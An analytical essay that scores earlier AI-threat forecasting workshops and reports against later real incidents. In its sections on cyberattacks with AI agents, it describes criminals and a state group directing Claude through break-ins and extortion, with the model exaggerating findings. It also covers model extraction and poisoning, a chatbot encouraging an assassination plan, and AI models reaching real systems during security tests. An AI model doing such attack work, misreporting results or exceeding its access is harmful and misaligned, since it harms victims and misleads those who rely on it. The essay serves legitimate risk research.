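The best example of the flag about physical force comes from another country. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza and announced that Hamas's hackers had been working there. Johnson expected that a US response of this kind would mean the United States had lost its lead in cyberspace and had no other way to stop an attack. But the Israeli military said it had defeated the cyberattack before it sent the aircraft. The flag could therefore appear without the weakness that the participants thought it would indicate.

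### Little expertise and a stable balance

Johnson also drew general conclusions from the workshop, including that "everyone can hack" in the future, because an attack would take very little technical expertise and people could buy the means online as easily as an app.

This was largely right for common crimes. Merrill and Weber describe how ransomware services opened up attacks to many more people. Developers build the malware and rent it to customers, who need far less skill. AI tools have since reduced the skill needed even further, a possibility that a 2017 workshop in Oxford examined more closely. But criminals were already renting out attacks in 2016, and the terrorists in the refrigerator story do the same.

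The claim does not hold for the most serious attacks. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in software updates that about 18,000 organisations installed. That took patience and considerable skill. The refrigerator attack would have needed both, along with years of watching the port.

The other conclusion, from a group of three participants, was that attackers and defenders would stay in their current balance. The group expected hacking to grow steadily and never go away. They added a doubt in brackets, "but is this a good assumption", and Johnson kept the claim and the doubt in the final list. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the report's title, which refers to the growing range of targets open to attack.

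Merrill and Weber's review offers evidence on both sides. They write that SolarWinds exposed an advantage for attackers that their own scenarios had not captured, and they cite a survey in which 54% of large organisations called their supply chains the greatest barrier to cyber resilience. But digital systems coped with the pandemic well enough to suggest that security had matured more than they had expected. The West Point participants were probably too optimistic about attacks through suppliers. Nobody can judge the rest of their claim, because they never said whether they would measure the balance by successful attacks, money lost or time to recover.

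### May 2017: weaponised AI in 2027

The organisers devoted their next workshop to AI. Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017) counts 47 participants, among them staff of the Secret Service, Intel, Lockheed Martin and Capital One, who wrote 22 futures set in 2027. Four researchers then studied the worksheets separately for 30 days and met for a day to agree on the main threats. Vanatta and Johnson say they settled on the three "most interesting". That is a reasonable way to choose topics for discussion, but it gives sponsors no reason to think these threats were the most likely.

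The workshop report, *The New Dogs of War* by Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues (2017), includes eight short stories based on the workshop's scenarios. In seven of them somebody is, or may be, deliberately using or sabotaging the AI system, and only one is plainly about a failure. The scenarios extend to the end of 2027, so those without a matching incident could still get one.

The first threat is surveillance and coercion. An adversary's AI system combines a person's social media posts, medical records, camera footage and location data, finds a weakness and uses it to force the person to act. In one story, a man on a London train shows a Goldman Sachs programmer a compromising video of herself and tells her to insert code into the bank's trading bots. In another, a Chinese student in Oregon discovers that a state programme has been deleting her texts to keep her away from American friends.

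Parts of this scenario have happened. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used its models to work on a tool for monitoring protests against China in Western countries. Criminals have also used AI during computer break-ins that ended in extortion. But there is no well-documented case of the full sequence, in which an AI system picks out an employee, finds the secret and turns the employee into an agent. Victims would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

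In the second threat, the "AI weapons factory", an American technology billionaire moves his researchers to a small, rich country to build a system that manages energy and ends climate change. His hosts use it to direct an army of robots against their neighbours. The nearest real event is much milder. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Americans had made the technology for civilian use and had no say in its military use. Nobody is known to have been harmed, so it would not qualify as an incident.

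Johnson and colleagues argued that such a factory would be almost impossible to find. A nuclear programme needs plutonium and centrifuges, while an AI programme needs little physical material and could look like a video game studio. This argument has held up for software that guides a small drone, which can run on cheap hardware that nobody tracks. It has held up less well for the most capable models, because training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of these chips to China because it can control them. The report contained the beginnings of this approach, since it suggested a debate on whether owners should have to register hardware that enables AI.

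The third threat, "careless destabilization", covers job losses and a collapse of trust in technology. These harms are slow, so they are hard to match with dated incidents, but one of the stories is more specific. A Houston refuse worker sits in a self-driving truck, waiting to lose his job, and reads that London has had to rehire its drivers after a series of safety incidents that some people blame on the drivers' union. No such sabotage by displaced drivers has come to light. Employers have reversed automation for more ordinary reasons. In August 2025, for example, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts after admitting that it still needed the staff whose work it had given to a voice bot.

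### Faulty AI doctors

Two of the eight stories are about medical AI. In "A Hole in the Heart", AI doctors tell a Nigerian mother that her six-month-old son has sickle cell disease. No treatment works and he dies. She learns that babies across the country are dying with the same diagnosis, and that the systems are much worse than everyone believed.

In "Trust Fall", a doctor in rural Taiwan has relied on a medical AI system for two years. When it recommends the wrong drug for a routine stomach complaint, she overrules it. Afterwards she wonders how often it has been wrong before and who might be behind the error. The team called its worksheet "Hacked Doctor", so it evidently had an attacker in mind.

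Trusted medical machines had gone wrong long before 2017. Between 1985 and 1987, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses for at least six patients. This is only a general precedent, because the Therac-25 did not diagnose patients or recommend treatment.

At least one real incident had the same mechanism as the wrong diagnosis in the Nigerian story, on a far smaller scale. In 2025 a London man was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI tool had added the diagnosis to a summary of his medical records, along with the address of a nonexistent hospital, and a member of staff had saved the summary without correcting the error. Nothing suggests that he suffered lasting harm.

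Research supported the story's larger point that a hidden flaw can hurt the people with the least power to complain. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The harm was a lack of extra help rather than a false diagnosis, so the case matches the story only in theme.

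"Trust Fall" resembles the history of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Internal documents described by the news site STAT in 2018 show that specialists had found some of its advice "unsafe and incorrect". For one hypothetical patient who was already bleeding severely, it suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Nobody has publicly tied the advice to an injury. There appears to be no recorded case of a hacker altering a medical AI system's advice to harm patients, as the team originally imagined, but this could still happen by the end of 2027.

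Obvious mistakes are also the easy ones for doctors to catch. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used system that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. When it gives no warning, staff have nothing to overrule, and so many false alarms make real ones easier to ignore.

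Neither story includes patients who consult a chatbot without involving a doctor. In 2025 physicians described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning.

### Later exercises and the missing review

The Threatcasting Lab later studied other dangers. Its members also turned one result of the 2017 workshop into a short comic, *Engineering a Traitor*, in which an AI system singles out an Army captain, distorts his view of the world and gradually radicalises him without his noticing. Vanatta and Johnson explain that senior leaders often lack the time to read a technical report but will read four pages of comics.

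The closest recorded case to radicalisation by AI is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and it had encouraged him. This is a mechanism match, although nobody had set out to radicalise him.

*Thinking Like a Futurist* (Brown, 2021) discusses two later projects of the lab, one on weapons of mass destruction and cyberspace and the other on extremism in the United States. The Army Cyber Institute sponsored the research, and Brian David Johnson, who ran the first workshops, sat on the committee that supervised it. Brown opposes attempts to predict the future and thinks futurists should try to "get it right" rather than "be right". In Brown's view, the best result of a workshop is a discovery that changes how people see the world.

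That standard is hard to apply except in hindsight. A new idea can change how an army sees the world and still be wrong, leading the army to prepare for the wrong thing. Brown's two case studies compare ways of drawing conclusions from the worksheets but don't test whether earlier conclusions came true.

Neither the Threatcasting Lab nor the Army Cyber Institute appears to have published a review of its own flags, although they had the means to do so. In the 2016 report, Johnson promised to monitor the flags constantly and set milestones for 2020 and 2024. Two years later, the organisers suggested using the flags to test their accuracy. The only checks in the first report are news stories attached to two flags, one on election hacking and one on a police robot. Merrill and Weber's review of the Berkeley scenarios has gaps, but it shows that organisers can publicly admit a bad miss.

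France ran the best-known European exercise of this kind. The defence ministry's innovation agency and the university Paris Sciences et Lettres set up Red Team Défense, in which science fiction writers and illustrators worked with military and scientific advisers from 2020 to 2023. In one scenario, a pirate nation threatens the French spaceport in Guiana. In another, people live in separate digital bubbles that determine what they believe is real, an idea close to West Point's "War on Reality". The scenarios cover the years 2030 to 2060, so no one can score them yet. The ministry kept some of them secret, so outsiders will be able to score those only if it releases them.

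Military scenarios can be mistaken for incidents. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking its targets. News organisations around the world reported this as a test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

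### The public record of autonomous weapons

The 2016 participants expected autonomous killing to arrive in stages. Remotely controlled machines had already killed people, including in July 2016, when Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman with a bomb. The participants expected AI or partly autonomous systems to kill next, followed by fully autonomous systems. They thought society would accept fully autonomous killing first in military operations abroad and then in policing at home.

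The best-known possible example of the last stage comes from Libya. In March 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces allied with the government had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anybody in that mode, and the manufacturer denied that the drone attacks without an operator's decision. In Ukraine, many drones can now steer themselves over the final stretch when jamming cuts the radio link, but the pilot has usually chosen the target by then.

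Police have not reached that stage. In November 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let officers use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, but a person would still have made the decision. The supervisors reversed the vote a week later after protests.

The more troubling reports concern software that helps people choose targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. The US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 reportedly also involved AI-enabled targeting.

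Johnson and colleagues came close, in one respect, to anticipating the use of AI to select bombing targets. They complained in 2017 that the debate about killer robots had drawn attention away from simpler AI weapons that collect data on individuals, and they described how such a system would merge many records into a profile of one person. But they expected criminals and hostile states to use the profiles for blackmail. They did not describe an army using them to list people to bomb, with an officer reviewing each name for a few seconds.

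## 2017 to 2018: the Oxford workshop on malicious use of AI and the attacks that followed

On 19 and 20 February 2017, six months after the first West Point workshop, 36 people met in Oxford to discuss "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) chaired the meeting. The participants included AI researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, lawyers, computer security experts and drone specialists. On the first day they heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed threats and possible defences in small groups. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. They did not vote on the threats, so there is no ranking of threats to compare with later incidents.

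A year later, 26 authors from 14 institutions published the results, along with their own further research, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). The paper describes eight digital, five physical and six political scenarios and illustrates some with short stories. It presents the scenarios as plausible illustrations, not definitive forecasts, and says that some may not be technically possible within five years. The scores below exclude the political scenarios, which mostly concern surveillance and propaganda.

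### Five years or ten

The report looks five years ahead, though journalists and researchers have also cited it as looking five to ten years ahead. Brundage and colleagues limit themselves to technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that were plausible "in the next 5 years". They discuss a later period only in a separate chapter on how attack and defence might eventually balance out.

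The longer horizon apparently comes from the publicity. In a University of Cambridge press release, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of "the next five to ten years", and Gizmodo and other outlets repeated the phrase. Another co-author, Haydn Belfield, went back to five years in CSER's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019). The horizon therefore ended in February 2023. The difference matters because most of the digital scenarios came true between 2023 and 2026.

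### Why AI should change the threats

The argument starts from six properties of AI. The same techniques serve good and bad purposes. A trained system can do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can copy it to do the task many more times. AI can outperform people at some tasks. It lets attackers stay anonymous and distant from their victims. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish papers and code. AI systems also have weaknesses. For example, an image that looks normal to people can fool a classifier.

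Brundage and colleagues predict three changes from these properties. The first is that existing threats should grow, because cheap, easily copied tools let more people attack, attack more often and choose targets that were not worth the effort before. Their main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from someone the victim knows. This takes skilled work, so attackers have had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. Software that does the research and writing removes much of that trade-off. Greater distance from victims might also make people more willing to attack, since military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress.

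New threats should also appear. No human team could steer every drone in a swarm of thousands, and few people can imitate another person's voice convincingly, but software might do both. Defenders who adopt AI also take on its weaknesses. If many robots run the same software, one trick could make them all fail at once.

Lastly, typical attacks should become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

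The argument applies only if nobody develops adequate defences, which makes it hard to refute. Its premise about rapid spread has aged least well. That premise described the research culture of 2017, but companies now keep many of the most capable models on their own servers, where they can watch for abuse and close accounts. Brundage and colleagues raised this "central access" model as a possible safeguard, but it does not help against models that anyone can download and run privately.

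By design, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* excludes accidents, indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise when well-meaning groups compete, such as a race that leads AI developers to neglect safety. This kept the paper focused but limited how many of the later incidents it could cover. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg one month after publication, but the only car crashes in the paper are ones that attackers cause.

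By 2026 attacks had become harder to distinguish from accidents, even in computer security. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means. The testers had not intended to break into those systems, so these incidents fall outside a report on malicious use.

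### Thirteen scenarios and the first cases

The table gives the earliest well-documented case for each digital and physical scenario, or the closest case if none matches exactly. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, since investigators often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a message.

| Scenario | First or closest case | Match by February 2023 | Match by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
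| AI writes personalised phishing messages or impersonates contacts | State-linked groups drafted phishing text with OpenAI's models, reported February 2024 | Theme | Mechanism |
| AI finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them | Chinese state-sponsored espionage, September 2025 | None | Mechanism |
| AI selects targets and adapts during a break-in | Data theft and extortion, mid-2025 | None | Mechanism |
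| Human-like bots overwhelm an online service | AI companies' web crawlers overloaded sites in 2025, without malice | None | Theme |
| AI does criminals' routine work, such as talking to ransomware victims | A ransomware group's negotiation chatbot, 2025 | None | Mechanism |
| AI picks victims by wealth and willingness to pay | AI set ransom amounts from stolen financial records, 2025 | None | Theme |
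| Attackers poison or otherwise exploit AI in applications | Spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter, from late 2017 | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Attackers copy a private model by querying it | OpenAI's allegation against the Chinese company DeepSeek, January 2025 | None | Mechanism |
| Terrorists repurpose commercial AI systems, such as drones | Attack on Venezuela's president with piloted drones, August 2018 | Theme | Theme |
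| AI gives unskilled attackers expert abilities | A bomber consulted a chatbot in California, May 2025 | None | Theme |
| A few people attack with many autonomous drones | Ukrainian crews using coordination software, 2025 | None | Mechanism |
| Swarms of cooperating robots attack | Israeli drones in Gaza, May 2021 | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Autonomy lets attackers act from further away | Killing of an Iranian scientist, November 2020 | Mechanism | Mechanism |

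Three of the 13 scenarios had a mechanism match within five years, a hit rate of 23%. One of these, the Gmail case, had a precedent in March 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages. Excluding the Gmail case lowers the hit rate to 15%. By December 2026, nine scenarios (69%) had a match. On the ten-year reading, that figure is provisional until February 2028.

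The three matches in time are also less impressive than they look. Intelligence officers or soldiers were responsible for the two physical attacks. The authors defined malicious use loosely enough that it can include states, but they were especially worried about small groups and individuals who might attack with robots. Counting only criminals and terrorists would leave just the Gmail case.

The five late digital matches are not independent successes either, because they all depend mainly on one technical advance, large language models. These became widely available after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brundage and colleagues correctly identified several jobs that attackers would want to automate, but they had expected attackers to benefit particularly from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

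In the meantime, attackers also did much of what the phishing scenario describes without AI, using ordinary automation. From 2019, the malware Emotet used stolen email conversations to send victims infected replies that seemed to come from people they knew. The harm itself may therefore have grown before 2023, even though AI cases were scarce.

Some judgements in the table are debatable. The criminal who used stolen accounts to set a ransom was estimating what the victim would pay, but had already chosen the victim, so the case counts only as a theme match. DeepSeek allegedly trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which is a way of copying a model's abilities. The scenario also describes recovering the model's internal parameters, which no attacker is known to have done.

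### Cyberattacks with AI agents

In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected such attacks within 12 months. The strongest evidence of such attacks appeared about eight years later.

In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The tool helped break in, analysed the stolen records and drafted the ransom notes, while a person directed the operation. This is good evidence for the claim that AI would let one attacker do the work of several.

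Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case with much less human involvement. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them and stole data. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

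The operation mostly relied on freely available security-testing tools, as one would expect if AI mainly reduces the work that known methods require. Claude exaggerated its findings, reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. These mistakes slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results.

A state can already pay skilled hackers, so its use of AI is a poor test of whether AI brings in new attackers. Events in late 2026 are more informative. On 22 September Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, deals with agentic attack frameworks, which let AI agents carry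 out many steps of a break-in. Many of these frameworks began as tools for testing an organisation's own defences.

The agency's account closely fits the prediction about existing threats. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough but gave attackers no new kind of capability. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency said that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

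The European Commission, one of the victims, detected an attack on 22 October 2026. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) describes more than ten days of reported disruption to payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), the EU had not previously reported an attack that used an AI tool. The Commission has not said who was behind it.

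The predictions about the character of attacks have been less accurate. AI agents that search everything for a forgotten password or an unprotected system are more indiscriminate than finely targeted. They are also noisy, so for now defenders can detect them fairly easily. Whether AI hides the attacker depends partly on where the model runs. Anthropic could link the September 2025 campaign to a Chinese group because the group had used the company's own service. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no such record with an AI company.

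### Drones with pilots and drones with AI

For the physical scenarios, the score depends heavily on whether a person or AI guides the weapon. Armed groups were using drones before the Oxford workshop. In October 2016, a drone booby-trapped by Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Brundage and colleagues cite drone attacks by Islamic State and Hamas and acknowledge that people were flying the drones.

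Such attacks became more common and deadlier. In August 2018 attackers flew two drones carrying explosives towards President Nicolás Maduro during a speech in Caracas, injuring several soldiers. Mexican drug cartels have dropped bombs from drones since about 2020. Hamas used drones against Israeli observation posts in its attack of 7 October 2023. In August 2025 a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia, which authorities blamed on dissident guerrillas, killed at least a dozen officers.

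People piloted the drones in these attacks. In other cases, including an attack on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, armed groups have sent drones along preset routes by satellite navigation, which requires neither a pilot nor AI to recognise a target. There appears to be no well-documented attack in which a terrorist or criminal group used AI to choose or pursue its victims. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* correctly predicted that cheap drones would spread to such groups. It also warned about AI taking over from the pilot, a capability that has so far reached armies and intelligence services first.

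The Iranian case is the clearest of these. In November 2020 a machine gun mounted on a pickup truck killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. *The New York Times* later reported that an Israeli operator had fired it by satellite link from more than 1,000 miles away, while AI software corrected for the signal delay, the gun's movement and the speed of the victim's car. This counts as a mechanism match because AI made it practical to shoot from that distance, though a person still decided to shoot, and a stricter scorer could require a weapon that acts alone.

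Six months later the Israeli military reportedly used a swarm of AI-coordinated drones in Gaza to find and attack militants. It is unclear how much the drones did without human direction.

An attack with many drones can still need many operators. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own operator, although Ukraine's security service said AI could take over if a drone lost its signal. Other Ukrainian crews have used software that lets several drones divide an attack among themselves, which reduces the number of people needed. This is closer to the scenario of a few people controlling many drones, but on a much smaller scale than the thousands that Brundage and colleagues mention.

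None of the short stories in the report has come true. In one, a cleaning robot follows a ministry's own robots into the building, recognises the finance minister and explodes beside her. In another, criminals use AI to keep finding new software flaws for their ransomware, WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of devices and demands €300 from each victim.

### Were these dangers already known?

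Critics can fairly say that much of the report restates dangers that specialists already knew about. The name WannaLaugh, for example, echoes WannaCry, the real ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, between the workshop and the report's publication, and demanded $300.

In "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scenarios were "already occurring in limited form", and they cite much of the evidence for this. In 2016 researchers at the security company ZeroFox had shown that software could write tweets tailored to a person's interests and get many people to click on a link. That year the US defence research agency DARPA also held a contest in which programs attacked one another and defended themselves without human help, though the winner did badly against human experts.

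Demonstrating that an attack can work doesn't show that anybody will find it worthwhile. Seven and a half years passed between ZeroFox's experiment and the first well-documented use of AI by state-linked groups to draft phishing messages. Someone who only read the news in 2016 could have named this threat, and the Oxford report added little about when it would arrive. The report was more useful in explaining why cheap automation would matter even if it produced no new kind of attack. British officials described much the same effect in November 2026.

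About 40 people met for a workshop at Arizona State University on 24–26 February 2017, days after the Oxford workshop, and their discussions give a rough idea of what other experts were saying. New Equipment Digest's *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)* (2017) describes how participants submitted worst-case scenarios in advance, then split into attacking and defending teams. The scenarios included AI-driven malware, election interference, stock-market manipulation and war. One organiser, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, cited research on altering traffic signs so that a self-driving car misreads them.

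The Arizona workshop overlapped considerably with the Oxford one in both content and people. Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired sessions in Arizona, according to CSER, and the centre's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had also been in Oxford, was another of the organisers. The two workshops therefore can't count as independent forecasts, and neither can be used as a clean baseline for the other.

In the malware session, the defenders argued that an advanced AI attack would need so much computing power and communication that it would be easy to spot. The attackers replied that they could hide this activity behind something innocent, such as an addictive video game. So far the defenders' argument looks stronger because the attack frameworks of 2026 are noisy, but the UK agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

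The Arizona participants also discussed failures, which the Oxford report excluded. The programme, Arizona State University's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists sessions on the unintended side effects of an AI system's goals and on people gradually losing control over their society. The scenarios had to be set five to 25 years ahead, which could be as late as 2042, so a final hit rate can't be calculated yet. One partial match came in May 2023, when a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, briefly pushed down US share prices. The match is in theme at most, because nobody has shown that the person who made the image was trying to move the market.

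None of the Oxford authors appears to have published a scenario-by-scenario review. Belfield's 2019 article discusses new advances and threats, but it came too early to judge a five-year horizon. Two of his co-authors on the 2018 report, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. In its account of the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that it had expected these capabilities to develop but that the speed stood out. Yet the campaign came more than two and a half years after the report's five-year horizon had ended.

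## 2019: University College London's ranking of AI-enabled crimes and the crimes later recorded

In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL) held a two-day residential workshop where, unlike at the Oxford one, delegates ranked the threats. Of the 31 delegates, 14 were academics, seven worked for private companies and ten came from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the College of Policing. They looked up to 15 years ahead, to early 2034.

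The organisers had collected examples of AI crime from research papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture, and delegates could add their own. The examples could include acts that weren't yet illegal, because the organisers assumed that the law could change to cover them.

### From sticky notes to a severity score

Delegates worked in groups of four to six. They wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid of 16 squares shaped like a bell curve, with one square at each end and four in the middle column. Each group filled in separate grids for harm, profit, achievability and how hard the crime would be to defeat. "Profit" meant achieving the criminal's aim, which could be making money, spreading terror or ruining someone's reputation. When rating harm, delegates had to assume that the crime would succeed.

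The delegates had to choose between crimes, since only one could occupy the grid's most harmful square. A crime at the low end is therefore one they judged less harmful than the others, not harmless.

The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the groups' scores. They then rescaled each measure so that its mean was zero and its standard deviation one, and combined the four:

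severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

Despite the name, high "defeatability" means that a crime is hard to defeat. Achievability plus defeatability represents the chance of success, and harm plus profit represents the damage. The score is the lower of the two totals, so an easy but trivial crime scores low, as does a devastating one that nobody could carry out.

Suppose, with invented values, that fraud by cloned voice gets 1.0 for achievability, 0.8 for defeatability, 0.7 for harm and 0.4 for profit. Its chance of success is 1.8 and its damage is 1.1, so its severity is 1.1, the lower of the two. Suppose that stalking gets 0.9, 0.4, −1.5 and −0.5. Its chance of success is 1.3 and its damage is −2.0, so its severity is −2.0. The severity of a crime like this depends almost entirely on the judgement about harm. If new technology made stalking twice as easy, its severity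 would stay at −2.0, but if the delegates had put its harm at 1.0, its severity would have been 0.5.

The organisers sorted the results into eight levels to avoid "spurious precision". The number of crimes is 18 in their analysis but 20 in the published descriptions and in UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), so it is unclear whether every description had its own score. The comparison below uses all 20 and keeps the organisers' high, medium and low groups.

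### What has happened so far

| Rating | Crime | Clearest case by early December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation | Cloned-voice fraud against a UK energy firm, March 2019 | Mechanism |
| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | No known case | None |
| High | Tailored phishing | State-linked groups drafting messages with OpenAI's models, reported 2024 | Mechanism |
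| High | Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Theft through a trading bot linked to Grok, May 2026 | Theme |
| High | Large-scale blackmail | Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Mechanism |
| High | AI-authored fake news | Websites full of AI-written false stories, from 2023 | Mechanism |
| Medium | Criminal use of military robots | No known case | None |
| Medium | "Snake oil" (fraudulent products sold as AI) | "Quantum AI" investment scams, from 2020 | Mechanism, with precedent |
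| Medium | Data poisoning | Propaganda apparently aimed at chatbots' training data, reported 2025 | Theme |
| Medium | Learning-based cyberattacks | Chinese state-sponsored espionage, 2025 | Mechanism |
| Medium | Autonomous attack drones | Criminals' drones, flown by pilots | Theme |
| Medium | Online eviction (cutting people off from essential services) | No well-documented case with AI | None |
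| Medium | Tricking face recognition | Fake tax invoices in China, 2018 to 2021 | Mechanism, with precedent |
| Medium | Market bombing (trading in order to damage a market) | No known case | None |
| Low | Bias exploitation (gaming search and recommendation systems) | AI-written pages made to climb Google's rankings, 2023 | Mechanism, with precedent |
| Low | Burglar bots | No known case | None |
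| Low | Evading AI detection | No well-documented case | None |
| Low | AI-authored fake reviews | Reviews written with the Rytr service, alleged 2024 | Mechanism |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | Chatbots that posed as a Massachusetts professor, 2025 court case | Theme |
| Low | Forgery | Fake Frank Ocean songs, 2023 | Mechanism |

Ten of the 20 crimes have a mechanism match: four of the six rated high, three of the eight rated medium and three of the six rated low. Three of the ten had precedents. People were gaming search engines long before 2019, the cryptocurrency scheme BitConnect had promised profits from a trading bot before it collapsed in January 2018, and the Chinese tax fraudsters began fooling a face recognition system that year. Without those three, the figures are four of six, one of eight and two of six. The high group has the largest share of matches either way, but reclassifying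 one or two crimes could change that. Because a single incident is enough for a match, the table can't show whether the delegates rated the most damaging crimes highest.

A rank correlation between the delegates' order and the number of cases would be a better test, but nobody has counted cases of all 20 crimes. The closest available count is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was the first edition to put a figure on losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The report records 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, but its breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the complaints.

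Four of the FBI's types roughly correspond to single crimes on the UCL list. In 2025 people filed 1,764 AI-related complaints about extortion, 803 about phishing, 763 about harassment or stalking and 63 about copyright and counterfeiting. The delegates rated the first two high and the last two low, which matches the order of the complaints, but with only four crimes this would happen by chance one time in six. Phishing also drew only 40 more complaints than harassment or stalking, and victims can seldom tell whether software wrote a phishing message. The delegates also rated driverless vehicles high, and including them would put a highly rated crime at the bottom because there is no known case.

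### Impersonation by voice and video

Audio and video impersonation ranked first overall and scored highly on all four measures. Delegates imagined criminals posing as someone's child in a video call to elderly parents, phoning to get access to secure systems, or faking video of a public figure to sway opinion. Criminals had already impersonated family members without AI. In *AI enabled future crime*, Greatrix mentions cases in Mexico in which actors played the relatives.

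A real case followed within a month, in March 2019, when the head of a UK energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his chief executive and sent nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account. *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a joint report by the security company Trend Micro, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the EU police agency Europol, attributes the voice to deepfake audio. In 2024 the engineering company Arup lost $25 million after an employee joined a video call in which, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), every other participant was synthetic.

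The delegates expected impersonation for money to be easier against individuals than against institutions. That seems right for the number of attempts, since *The Deepfakes We Missed* finds that voice scams on families make up a larger share of reported incidents. But an institution can lose far more in a single scam. The FBI received 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier, with losses averaging about $224,000. Distress calls, which can involve the cloned voice of a relative, cost victims just over $5 million in total.

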